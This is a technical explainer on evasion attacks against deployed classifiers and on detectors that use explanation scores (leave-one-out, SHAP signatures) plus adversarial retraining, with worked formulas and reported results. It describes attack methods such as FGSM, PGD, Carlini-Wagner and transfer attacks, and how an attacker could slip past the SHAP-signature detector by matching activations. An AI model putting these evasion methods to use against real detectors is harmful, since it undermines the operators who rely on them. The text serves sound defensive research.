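# Detecting evasion attacks on deployed classifiers with explanation scores and adversarial retraining

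## Evasion attacks, explanation scores and adversarial training: the basics

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "cat" or "automobile", network connections into "normal" or "intrusion", and payments into "genuine" or "fraud". Most classifiers in use today learned their rule from labelled examples. Such a rule can score well on ordinary test data and still fail under an evasion attack, which is a deliberate change to an input that makes an already trained classifier give the wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 and credits two research groups with independently finding an effective general method in 2013.

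Defenders can train the classifier on attacked inputs so that fewer attacks work, or leave it unchanged and try to recognise attacked inputs as they arrive. One way to recognise them is to use explanation scores, which measure how much each feature of an input (each pixel, sensor reading or table column) contributed to one prediction. Many authors call them feature importance scores or attributions. Researchers devised these scores to help people understand a model's answers, and only later used them to detect attacks. This use relies on a guess about how attacks change the scores.

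### A definition, and where it stops

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, give a definition that most of the literature shares. Let $f$ be a classifier that maps a list of numbers to a class, $x$ an input and $c$ its correct class. A change $\delta$ turns $x$ into an adversarial example $x' = x + \delta$ if

$$f(x') \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon .$$

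The number $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget, the largest change allowed. Fidel and colleagues write a strict inequality, but allowing equality fits the attacks below, which often use the whole budget. The bars denote the size of the change, which is commonly measured in one of three ways. $L_0$ counts the features that changed, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one feature. If an attacker shifts three sensor readings by 0.3, 0 and 0.4, the change has size 2 under $L_0$, 0.5 under $L_2$ and 0.4 under $L_\infty$.

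A targeted attack tries to make a classifier predict one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that a classifier with 80 percent accuracy already gets 20 percent of inputs wrong without an attack. A fair test therefore starts from inputs that the classifier gets right.

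The budget $\epsilon$ is a proxy for a condition that is hard to write down, namely that the correct answer has not changed. The proxy is acceptable for photographs, because a person still sees the same car if every pixel changes only slightly. It fits other data less well. Network traffic and program files have to obey rules, and NIST cites work in which attacks borrowed from images produced inputs that could not exist. Real attackers may also ignore the budget. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. These changes don't require an optimisation algorithm, and some are plainly visible.

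### Attack, fault or drift

Many strange inputs don't come from an attacker. Malformed input is the wider term for any input unlike those the classifier was built to handle, whatever the cause. Suppose a classifier monitors a machine tool through a vibration sensor, and the sensor reports a level 50% higher than anything in the training data. An intruder on the plant network may have faked the reading, the sensor may have come loose, or the plant may have switched to a harder alloy last week. In the last case, the reading is correct but the classifier is out of date, which engineers call drift. Any of these can trigger the same detector, so a flag alone isn't enough to identify the cause. An intrusion calls for a security team, a loose sensor for a technician, and drift for new training data.

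Poisoning differs from evasion in that the attacker corrupts the training data or the model's parameters while the classifier is still learning. The classifier may then err on inputs that nobody has tampered with, so a check on incoming inputs can miss the damage entirely. NIST's taxonomy places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at deployment, and excludes flaws that arise without an adversary. An operator still has to work out which category a flagged input belongs to.

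### What the attacker knows, and the four test attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the parameters. NIST also includes knowledge of the defences in this category. An attack designed to get past a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the model's outputs, which may be labels alone or include confidence values, but according to NIST, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. A transfer attack avoids most of these queries. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full knowledge of how it works, and sends the resulting inputs to the real target, where many of them also succeed.

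Nearly all published tests of detectors use a small set of white-box attacks. These attacks use the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ does badly on input $x$ with correct label $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$, usually to raise the loss.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, in a single step: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
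- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, pulls the input back inside the budget.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the problem as an optimisation, searching for a small change that produces the wrong class, with a setting for how confident the wrong answer should be.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, approximates the classifier near the input by a linear one, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the class changes.

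Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, in which each feature has a weight, to explain why a single crude step can fool a classifier. Shift each of $n$ features by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight and the model's score moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 1,000 features, an average weight size of 0.1 and a budget of 0.01 per feature, the score moves by 1.0. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) made one neural network misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. A defender therefore cannot rely on low confidence alone to detect these attacks.

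The standard forms of FGSM, PGD and the other two attacks need gradients, which an attacker can compute for a neural network but not for a decision tree. An attacker targeting a tree-based classifier therefore has to use black-box queries, a transfer attack or a method designed for trees.

### Shapley values by hand

The most common explanation scores in this field are based on the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, dating from 1953, for dividing a jointly earned profit among the people who earned it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied this method to predictions, treating the features as the people and the model's output as the profit. They named the resulting family of methods SHAP.

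Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The contribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in output when feature $i$ is added, taken over every order of adding the features one at a time.

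A hypothetical fraud classifier uses two features. Its score when neither is known, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value, is 0.10. The score is 0.40 when only feature 1 is known, 0.20 when only feature 2 is known, and 0.80 when both are known. The features can be added in two orders, feature 1 first or feature 2 first.

| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
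| 2, then 1 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The contributions are 0.45 and 0.25, which sum to 0.70, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80. Alone, the features raise the score by 0.30 and 0.10, and the remaining 0.30 appears only when both are present. The Shapley value splits this joint effect equally. Leave-one-out, a simpler explanation score, measures the drop when each feature is removed from the full set. Here it would give 0.60 and 0.40, which sum to 1.00 instead of 0.70 because it counts the joint effect twice.

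Lundberg and Lee prove that, among scores that add up in this way, only the Shapley values satisfy all three of the following conditions. The scores must sum to the actual output (local accuracy), a missing feature must get zero (missingness), and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination (consistency). The proof establishes how to divide the credit for a given $v$, but not how to choose $v$.

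### The background data

A trained classifier usually expects a value for every feature, so "with feature 1 alone" has no meaning until somebody decides what to put in place of feature 2. SHAP methods take the replacement from background data, a sample of ordinary inputs, and average the model's output over it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, who compare 24 algorithms, show how much hangs on this. For a linear model the commonest version of the Shapley value reduces to

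$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient of the feature and $\mu_i$ its mean in the background data. Suppose a temperature reading of 80 degrees has a coefficient of 0.02. Against a background with a mean of 60 its score is 0.40. Against a background from a hot summer, with a mean of 75, its score is 0.10. The machine, the reading and the prediction are all the same.

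Replacing missing values with zero doesn't avoid the choice, because which value is coded as zero is often arbitrary. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model uses a man's height, weight and gender. Gender gets a score of 0 if "male" is coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model where "male" is coded as 1.

A further choice is how to handle correlated features. The marginal version fills the gaps from background rows regardless of the known values, so it can query the model on combinations that never occur, such as a very tall person with the weight of a child. The conditional version uses only replacements that are plausible given the known values. It is harder to estimate, and it can assign importance to features that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model without body mass index among its inputs, for which conditional values still gave body mass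 index high importance because it correlates with inputs such as arm circumference. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists the choice of $v$ among the main limitations of Shapley-based scores. Either version can be used for an alarm, provided that the version and the background stay the same between calibration and use, because a detector fitted to scores from one background may treat normal scores from another as suspect.

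### What the scores cost to compute

The formula runs over every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million. One data set in Chen and colleagues' comparison has 79 features and so roughly $6 \times 10^{23}$ subsets. A fast general method is unlikely because the exact computation is NP-hard. Practical methods either sample some of the subsets or use the structure of a particular kind of model.

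| Method | Access it needs | Work for one input | Quality of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Inputs and outputs of any model | Many model calls: sampled subsets times background rows | Vary from run to run; settle as the sample grows |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | The structure of the trees | Grows in proportion to tree size and number of background rows | Exact for the marginal version with the chosen background |
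| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | The structure, with counts of training examples at each branch | Leaves times depth squared, for each tree | Repeatable, but only approximate for the conditional version |
| DeepSHAP | The internals of a neural network | Grows with network size and number of background rows | Repeatable, but biased |

KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for the sampled subsets, and the coefficients are the scores. With 2,000 subsets and 100 background rows, it would make 200,000 model calls to explain a single input, which is difficult for a service that answers thousands of requests a second. Because the subsets are sampled randomly, the same normal input can get slightly different scores each time. A detector has to tolerate that variation, so it can miss an attack that shifts the scores only slightly. Chen and colleagues found that a variant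 of KernelSHAP converged fastest on data with 10 and with 79 features, but other sampling methods converged faster with 280.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling because each leaf of a decision tree depends only on the features along the path to it. DeepSHAP passes contributions backwards through a network layer by layer, using local approximations, so its scores only approximate the true Shapley values. A defender who owns the model can pick the method that suits it, but one who rents a classifier and sees only its outputs must use KernelSHAP or a similar method.

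### Why the reasons might give an attack away

An evasion attack flips a classifier's answer by making a small change to the input. The hypothesis behind detection is that this small change may still alter the reasons for the answer, producing a pattern that ordinary inputs do not show.

Shapley values sum to the output minus the base value, so an attack that lowers a fraud score from 0.80 to 0.30 must lower the sum of the contributions by 0.50. This isn't very useful for detection, because the detector doesn't have the original input for comparison. It has one input, one answer and one set of scores, and must determine whether genuine inputs with that answer ever have similar scores. Suppose genuine frauds with a score of 0.80 always have contributions near 0.45 and 0.25, as in the worked example. A doctored payment that reaches 0.80 with contributions of −0.05 and 0.75 would stand out,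 but one with contributions of 0.44 and 0.26 would pass. The mathematics doesn't rule out the second case, so the hypothesis is an empirical claim about the attacks that people actually run.

Researchers have proposed two reasons why explanation scores might reveal an attack. Fidel and colleagues build on a distinction between robust features, such as the wheels of a car, and fragile ones, patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change can erase. An attacker limited to small changes can alter only the fragile features, so the explanation of an attacked input should give them unusually high weight. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) conjecture instead that attacks push inputs into an unstable region near the boundary between classes, where the scores become erratic. This would make attacks that push inputs well past the boundary harder to detect from the scores for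 the final answer, which is what they report.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training tries to make the attacks fail in the first place. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state its aim as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr].$$

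For each training example $x$ with label $y$, an attacker picks the change $\delta$ from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ that increases the loss the most. The trainer then picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data $D$. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch, replaces the examples with their attacked versions, keeps the correct labels, and takes an ordinary training step.

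Adversarial training reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM-attacked digits, and the error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error at 86.2 percent or above. When attacks still succeeded, the adversarially trained network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 81.4 percent. Mądry and colleagues, training against PGD, kept more than 89 percent accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Accuracy was higher against black-box and transfer attacks, above 95 percent on MNIST and above 64 percent on CIFAR-10. All of these results depend on the set $\mathcal{S}$, because a low worst-case loss does not measure robustness to changes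 outside it, such as cropping or blurring a web page. Adversarial training also takes extra computing and usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

Adversarial retraining applies the same idea to a model already in service, using attacks that the defender generates or captures. A captured attack is a fixed example that fooled the model under its old parameters, whereas the inner maximum is defined by the worst change against the current ones. Goodfellow and colleagues kept regenerating their attacks during training for this reason. A model that now classifies every captured example correctly may still misclassify the next attack from the same tool.

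### Measuring a detector

Most detectors produce a suspicion score and flag every input above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either, so neither means much without the other. Fidel and colleagues list a true positive rate of 84.5 percent at a false positive rate of 5 percent on CIFAR-10 for an earlier detector, which compares a classifier's outputs before and after coarsening the image.

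The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. If two attacked inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the attacked input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. However, an operator has to choose one threshold, and when attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can make most alarms false. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks when its threshold is set to keep false positives at a level the staff can handle.

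### From score to retraining

When an input arrives, the system computes the classifier's answer and its explanation scores. The detector compares the scores with those of normal inputs and flags the input if they differ too much. A person or a further check then reviews the flag and looks for the cause, which might be an intruder who left a trace in the logs, a dead sensor or a change of material on the production line. The phishing detector in NIST's account worked in a similar way, with uncertain cases going to security analysts.

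The review informs a risk estimate. NIST defines risk by how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be, and a detector's suspicion score measures neither. It may therefore be justified to stop a machine that can injure someone on weak evidence of an attack, but only to log a near-certain attack on a low-value decision.

The last step is retraining, which needs correct labels that the detector's flag does not supply. Attackers can also exploit retraining. NIST describes attack detectors in industrial plants that operators regularly retrain on new operating data to keep up with drift. An attacker who feeds in false sensor signals during that period can train the detector to accept them and so miss a later attack. Anyone adding flagged inputs to the training set must first rule out this kind of manipulation. The detector must also be recalibrated after retraining,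 because the retrained classifier gives different explanation scores. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that explanations of adversarially trained networks change less in response to small changes in the input, so a threshold that caught attacks on the old model may be too high for the new one.

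## Image classifiers: leave-one-out scores and SHAP signatures

In 2019 two research groups built detectors that use explanation scores to reveal attacks on image classifiers. Yang and colleagues built ML-LOO, which measures how widely an image's scores spread, and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2020. Fidel and colleagues trained a neural network on Shapley values taken from inside the classifier, which they call SHAP signatures, and presented their work at IJCNN the same year. Both groups worked with small images, mainly MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Later work reuses the same steps on other kinds of data. For example, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) applies SHAP to network traffic.

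### Blanking one value at a time

The leave-one-out score of a pixel value is the probability that the classifier loses when that value is blanked out:

$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c .$$

Here $c$ is the class the classifier chose, $f(x)_c$ is the probability it gave that class, and $x_{(i)}$ is the same image with value $i$ set to zero. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 for the full image and 0.88 with one value set to zero, that value scores 0.02. A negative score means setting the value to zero raised the probability. The formula uses the chosen class, so a defender can compute the score without knowing the correct one.

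Yang and colleagues compared these scores before and after a Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 images. The images looked unchanged, but their scores were much more spread out. A deployed detector has no original image to compare with, and it can't compare scores pixel by pixel with those of other images of the same class, because the object may be anywhere in the frame. The spread of the scores is a single number that doesn't depend on their positions, so it can be compared across images. Most attacked images had a wider spread than a randomly chosen natural image, so a threshold on the spread can separate many of them from natural images.

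The group tried three measures of spread: the standard deviation, the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the scores from their own median) and the interquartile range,

$$\mathrm{IQR}(\phi(x)) = Q_{0.75} - Q_{0.25},$$

the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. All three worked, and the interquartile range gave the highest AUC on each of the three attacks in that comparison. If the middle half of an image's scores lies between −0.001 and 0.002, for example, its interquartile range is 0.003.

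Yang and colleagues only conjecture why attacks widen the spread, but a two-class model shows one way it could happen. Such a model turns an internal score $s$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a small change $\Delta s$ moves the probability by about $p(1-p)\,\Delta s$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 at a probability of 0.60 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. If blanking a pixel changes $s$ by the same small amount in two images with these probabilities, the probability moves about 24 times as far in the less certain one. If this is the mechanism, a genuine image classified with low confidence should also have a wide spread and cause a false alarm. An attack that reaches 0.99 in the wrong class should have a narrow spread and escape detection, which would explain why the final scores alone work poorly against attacks of varied confidence.

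### Scores from the middle layers

To catch confident attacks as well, Yang and colleagues looked inside the network. They reasoned that a confidently misclassified image starts out close to the original and drifts towards the wrong class gradually, layer by layer, so neurons in the middle of the network may still show signs of uncertainty that the output has lost. They therefore computed a leave-one-out score for individual neurons as well. For a neuron $n$ with activation $f_n$, the score of value $i$ is

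$$\phi_{f_n}(x)_i = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)}).$$

Each neuron gets its own interquartile range. Neurons work on different scales, so the ranges can't just be added up. A logistic regression, fitted to attacked and normal images, weights each range and combines them into a single suspicion score. The "multi-layer" in the method's name refers to this use of neurons from several layers. Including the extra layers requires no further runs of the classifier, because each run on a blanked image already produces the activations of every layer.

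### How many attacks ML-LOO caught

The main test used a small convolutional network on MNIST and two standard designs, ResNet and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For each attack, the group altered 2,000 test images that the classifier had labeled correctly. They trained the detector on half of these, along with their originals, and tested it on the other half. The attacks included FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, JSMA (which changes only a few pixels) and the Boundary attack (which needs only the classifier's decisions).

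The table gives ML-LOO's results for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. The last column gives results for the detector when it was trained only on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on a different attack.

| Attack | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% | Caught at 5%, trained on Carlini-Wagner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | – |
| PGD | 0.999 | 96% | 98% | 48% |
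| FGSM | 0.997 | 82% | 99% | 14% |
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 89% | 96% | 96% |
| Boundary | 0.997 | 92% | 99% | 97% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 46% | 82% | 91% |

Yang and colleagues compared ML-LOO with three earlier detectors that also examine the classifier's hidden layers. KD+BU combines an estimate of how common the hidden features are with a measure of the network's uncertainty. LID estimates how many dimensions the data have around the input, and the Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from each class's typical features. On Carlini-Wagner images at 1% false positives, KD+BU caught 1%, LID 55%, Mahalanobis 57% and ML-LOO 86%. LID did better on JSMA, catching 98% at 5% false positives.

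ML-LOO's lead was smaller on other networks, and a high AUC could come with weak detection at low false positive rates. For Carlini-Wagner attacks on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.977 but caught only 33% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The Mahalanobis detector caught 48% despite a lower AUC of 0.966. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.958 and caught 7%. The group's main claim, that the method finds over 95% of the examples from most attacks, applies at a 10% false positive rate, which would mean 100,000 false alarms a day for a service that handles a million genuine images daily.

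The first three columns of results also assume that the defender knows which attack is coming, since each row has its own detector. The last column drops that assumption. Detection carries over almost fully to DeepFool and Boundary, which like Carlini-Wagner look for a small change in $L_2$ distance, but falls from 99% to 14% for FGSM. Yang and colleagues conclude from this test that detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner can detect unknown attacks. For FGSM that is too generous, since an alarm that rings for 5% of normal images and 14% of attacked ones is of little use. The fall for PGD is harder to interpret, because the transfer test seems to have used PGD images of mixed strength. (KD+BU's results there are identical to its results on the mixed-strength set, and differ from those in the main test.)

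Attack confidence matters just as much. In another experiment, the group trained ML-LOO on 1,000 Carlini-Wagner images, with the confidence setting drawn at random from the odd numbers 1 to 29. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 94% of attacks with the setting at 50, 42% of attacks from the training mixture, and 21% with the setting at 0. ML-LOO still did better than the three older detectors, which caught 6% to 17% of the mixture. Against PGD, ML-LOO caught 98% of strong attacks, 77% of mixed attacks and 23% of weak attacks.

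The weak Carlini-Wagner attack seems to be the same one used in the main test, because KD+BU scores exactly the same on both. If so, ML-LOO caught 98% of these images after training on that attack and 21% after training on slightly stronger versions of it. Using the middle layers made confident attacks detectable, but attacks that barely cross the decision boundary then became the hard ones to detect. An attacker who stays close to the boundary can benefit from this without knowing anything about the detector.

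### From 64 neurons to a signature of 640 values

Fidel and colleagues explain the classifier using its penultimate layer, the last before the output, rather than the pixels, because neurons at this depth represent high-level features of the image. For CIFAR-10, they used a 56-layer ResNet with 93.39% accuracy and 64 neurons in the penultimate layer. SHAP's method for neural networks estimates how far each neuron pushes the prediction towards or away from each of the ten classes, which gives 64 × 10 = 640 Shapley values per image. These values, listed in a fixed order, form the image's signature. The MNIST network has 128 neurons in this layer, so its signatures have 1,280 values.

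To build a training set, a program repeatedly and randomly picks a normal image, an attack, a distance measure, the attack's settings and a wrong target class. It keeps the altered image only if the classifier assigns it to the target class. The group varied the settings as well as the attacks so that the detector would learn more than the patterns produced by one tool.

| Data | Normal, training | Attacked, training | Normal, test | Attacked, test |
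|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19,463 | 10,134 | 9,339 | 7,995 |
| MNIST | 27,239 | 26,500 | 9,910 | 9,679 |

The detector is an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 16 neurons. It takes a signature as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1, with attacked images labelled 1 in training. A fifth of the training data was used to decide when to stop training. Tested on all attacks together, the detector reached an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST.

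To test detection of unknown attacks, Fidel and colleagues left out one combination of attack and distance measure at a time, trained on all the others, and tested on the missing one. The overall AUC was 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST, practically the same as before. Performance held up much better than ML-LOO's did in the transfer from Carlini-Wagner to FGSM, most likely because Fidel and colleagues trained on many attacks, while Yang and colleagues trained on one. The test is also easier than it seems because the missing attack can closely resemble those in the training set. When PGD under $L_2$ is left out, for example, the training set can still contain PGD under another distance measure, or the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same algorithm. A defender who trains on every known attack can expect to catch close variants of them, but the experiment provides less evidence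 about an attack that works on a different principle.

The false positive rates of both detectors probably look better than they would in service. Yang and colleagues used the originals of their attacked images as normal images, and the classifier had classified all of these correctly. Fidel and colleagues used 9,339 normal test images for CIFAR-10, whose standard test set has 10,000, so they probably kept the images that the classifier got right and left out the 661 that it got wrong. A genuine photograph of a car that the network mistakes for a cat may well have an odd signature too, and an operator would have to deal with the false alarm.

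There is also a question about what the Shapley values contribute. Once the network and the background data are fixed, the 64 activations of the penultimate layer determine all 640 values, so the signature can't contain information that the activations lack. If the values explain the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, the formula for linear models applies, and the value for neuron $i$ and class $j$ is

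$$\phi_{ij} = w_{ij}\,(a_i - \mu_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $\mu_i$ its mean in the background data and $w_{ij}$ its weight for that class. The signature is then just ten rescaled copies of the activations. This form may still be easier for a detector to learn from, but Fidel and colleagues don't compare it with a detector trained on the 64 activations directly. Their results show that the last hidden layer gives many attacks away. How much of that is due to the Shapley values remains open.

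### Robust and non-robust features

Fidel and colleagues take their distinction between robust and non-robust features from Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that adversarial examples come from the data and not from a defect in neural networks. The theory also explains why transfer attacks work, since different models trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features.

If an attack changes only the fragile features, the robust ones should still indicate the original class. Fidel and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a car that a PGD attack causes the classifier to label "cat". They draw each signature as a grid with one row per neuron and one column per class. The signatures of normal cars have five prominent rows, and those of normal cats share a cluster of high values in the upper middle. The attacked image's signature keeps two of the five car rows and gains part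 of the cat cluster. They interpret the two surviving rows as robust car features, the three missing rows as non-robust ones, and the new part of the cat cluster as non-robust cat evidence.

They call this reading speculation and ask for further research. It is based on a few pictures, and nobody in the study independently measured which neurons are robust. A two-dimensional map of all the signatures supports the detector more broadly. It shows ten clusters of normal images, one for each class, and a separate cluster of attacked ones. But the map would look much the same if attacks disturbed the penultimate layer for some other reason, such as the instability near class boundaries that Yang and colleagues suspect. A sharper test would first identify the fragile neurons by observing which ones change under small perturbations, then check whether those neurons contribute heavily to the signatures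 of new attacks.

### What each detector needs

| | ML-LOO | SHAP signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Attack examples for training | 1,000 for each detector | 10,134 for CIFAR-10, 26,500 for MNIST |
| Access to the classifier | Probabilities and hidden activations | Penultimate activations and the layer after them |
| Work for one CIFAR-10 image | 3,073 runs of the whole classifier | One run, plus Shapley values through the last layer |

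ML-LOO runs the classifier once on the full image and once more for each colour value it blanks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so this takes 3,073 runs. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels takes more than 150,000. Blanking larger patches would reduce the number of runs but would give a coarser map. A SHAP signature avoids this problem because the explanation starts after the classifier has condensed the image to 64 numbers.

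Unlike ML-LOO, the simple version of leave-one-out uses only the final probabilities, so it works on a rented classifier that returns them. An operator could also set its threshold from normal images alone, which ML-LOO doesn't allow. Fidel and colleagues suggest that their signatures might also support a detector that relies less on labelled attacks, but they didn't build one. They imagine a system that, like antivirus software, would keep collecting signatures of new attacks, and that would pass doubtful cases to a person.

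They also left adaptive attacks, those tailored to their detector, to future work, remarking that Shapley values are hard to attack because their computation isn't differentiable. This gives limited protection, because the signature depends only on the 64 activations. An attacker who made those match the activations of a genuine cat image would reproduce the cat's signature without computing a Shapley value.

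### A replication of a related detector

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-ran AmI, a face recognition detector that is related to these two and slightly older, published by Tao and colleagues in 2018. AmI finds the neurons that respond to features such as eyes and noses, strengthens them, and weakens the rest. It flags an image if the adjusted and original networks identify different people.

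Ma and Ye could not reproduce the published detection rates with the default settings of the published code. For two variants of an attack that pastes a patch onto the image, they got 19% and 40% instead of 97% and 98%. For FGSM, they got 66% instead of 91%. They then adjusted $\beta$, a parameter that controls how much the method strengthens the chosen neurons and that the original paper doesn't define. They matched the published figures exactly by lowering $\beta$ from 60 to 8 for the patch attack and to 12 for FGSM, but a defender can't tune a detector this way without knowing which attack is under way.

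Ma and Ye also point out that the original test contained only adversarial examples, so it could not measure false positives. They created 6,705 images with the Carlini-Wagner attack and ran AmI with $\beta$ at 5. The attack fooled the face classifier on 1,320 of them, and AmI flagged every one. But it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the classifier still got right, or 92%. Because AmI flagged nearly every image, its perfect detection rate on the successful attacks is weak evidence that it can distinguish them. The 92% isn't a false positive rate for untouched photographs, though, because those images had gone through the attack too.

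ML-LOO and the SHAP detector had better tests from the start. Both test sets included normal images, and ML-LOO's published results gave detection rates at fixed false positive rates. Ma and Ye's results don't transfer directly to these two detectors, but they show how much an explanation-based detector can depend on a setting barely mentioned in its paper. ML-LOO's weights depend in a similar way on the strength of the training attacks.

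Newer image detectors mostly use other signals from the classifier. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measures inconsistencies between layers and needs no attack examples for fitting. On ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, its combined score reached an AUC of 0.976 for previously unseen FGSM images. The baselines it names include LID but not ML-LOO or SHAP signatures. *NeuroTrace* (2026) uses a graph to record how a computation passes through the network. A single detector trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 attacks generally had an accuracy above 96%, and the paper's main comparison is with another graph-based method. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which uses a different kind of attribution from the feature scores here, reached an AUC of 0.982 for PGD and 0.880 for FGSM on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. We can't use these results to rank the new detectors against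 the old ones because the networks, attack settings and training data all differ.

### Shapley values as a repair tool for radio signals

A radio receiver that monitors unknown transmissions must first identify the modulation type, which is how the sender encoded the signal. Neural networks do this well, but small disturbances can fool them, just as they fool image classifiers. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to defend such a network, but detects attacks with a separate neural network that reads the raw signal. This detector let through about 97% of unattacked signals and caught nearly all PGD attacks of medium and high strength, but was less accurate on Carlini-Wagner attacks.

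The method uses Shapley values after it detects an attack. Each signal consists of 128 points in time, with two numbers per point. The method takes 330 attacked signals whose modulation type is known and computes how much each point contributes to the correct answer. It sums these contributions over all the signals and picks the points with the most negative totals, where the attack does the most damage. It then deletes those points from every attacked signal and retrains the classifier on 2,000 attacked examples with the same points missing. *Information Importance-Aware Defense against Adversarial Attack for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2024), an earlier version of the work, also used a small attacked sample to guide how it treated unknown signals.

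In simulations with eleven modulation types, the defence raised accuracy under the strongest FGSM, BIM (basic iterative method) and PGD attacks by about 25%, 51% and 34% compared with the undefended network. Part of that gain comes from adversarial retraining alone. To isolate the effect of deleting points, Dong and colleagues also retrained the classifier without deleting any, and it did clearly worse, especially under strong attacks. This comparison, which the SHAP detector lacks, gives better evidence that the explanation scores themselves contribute something, but it doesn't test them against a simpler way of choosing which points to delete.

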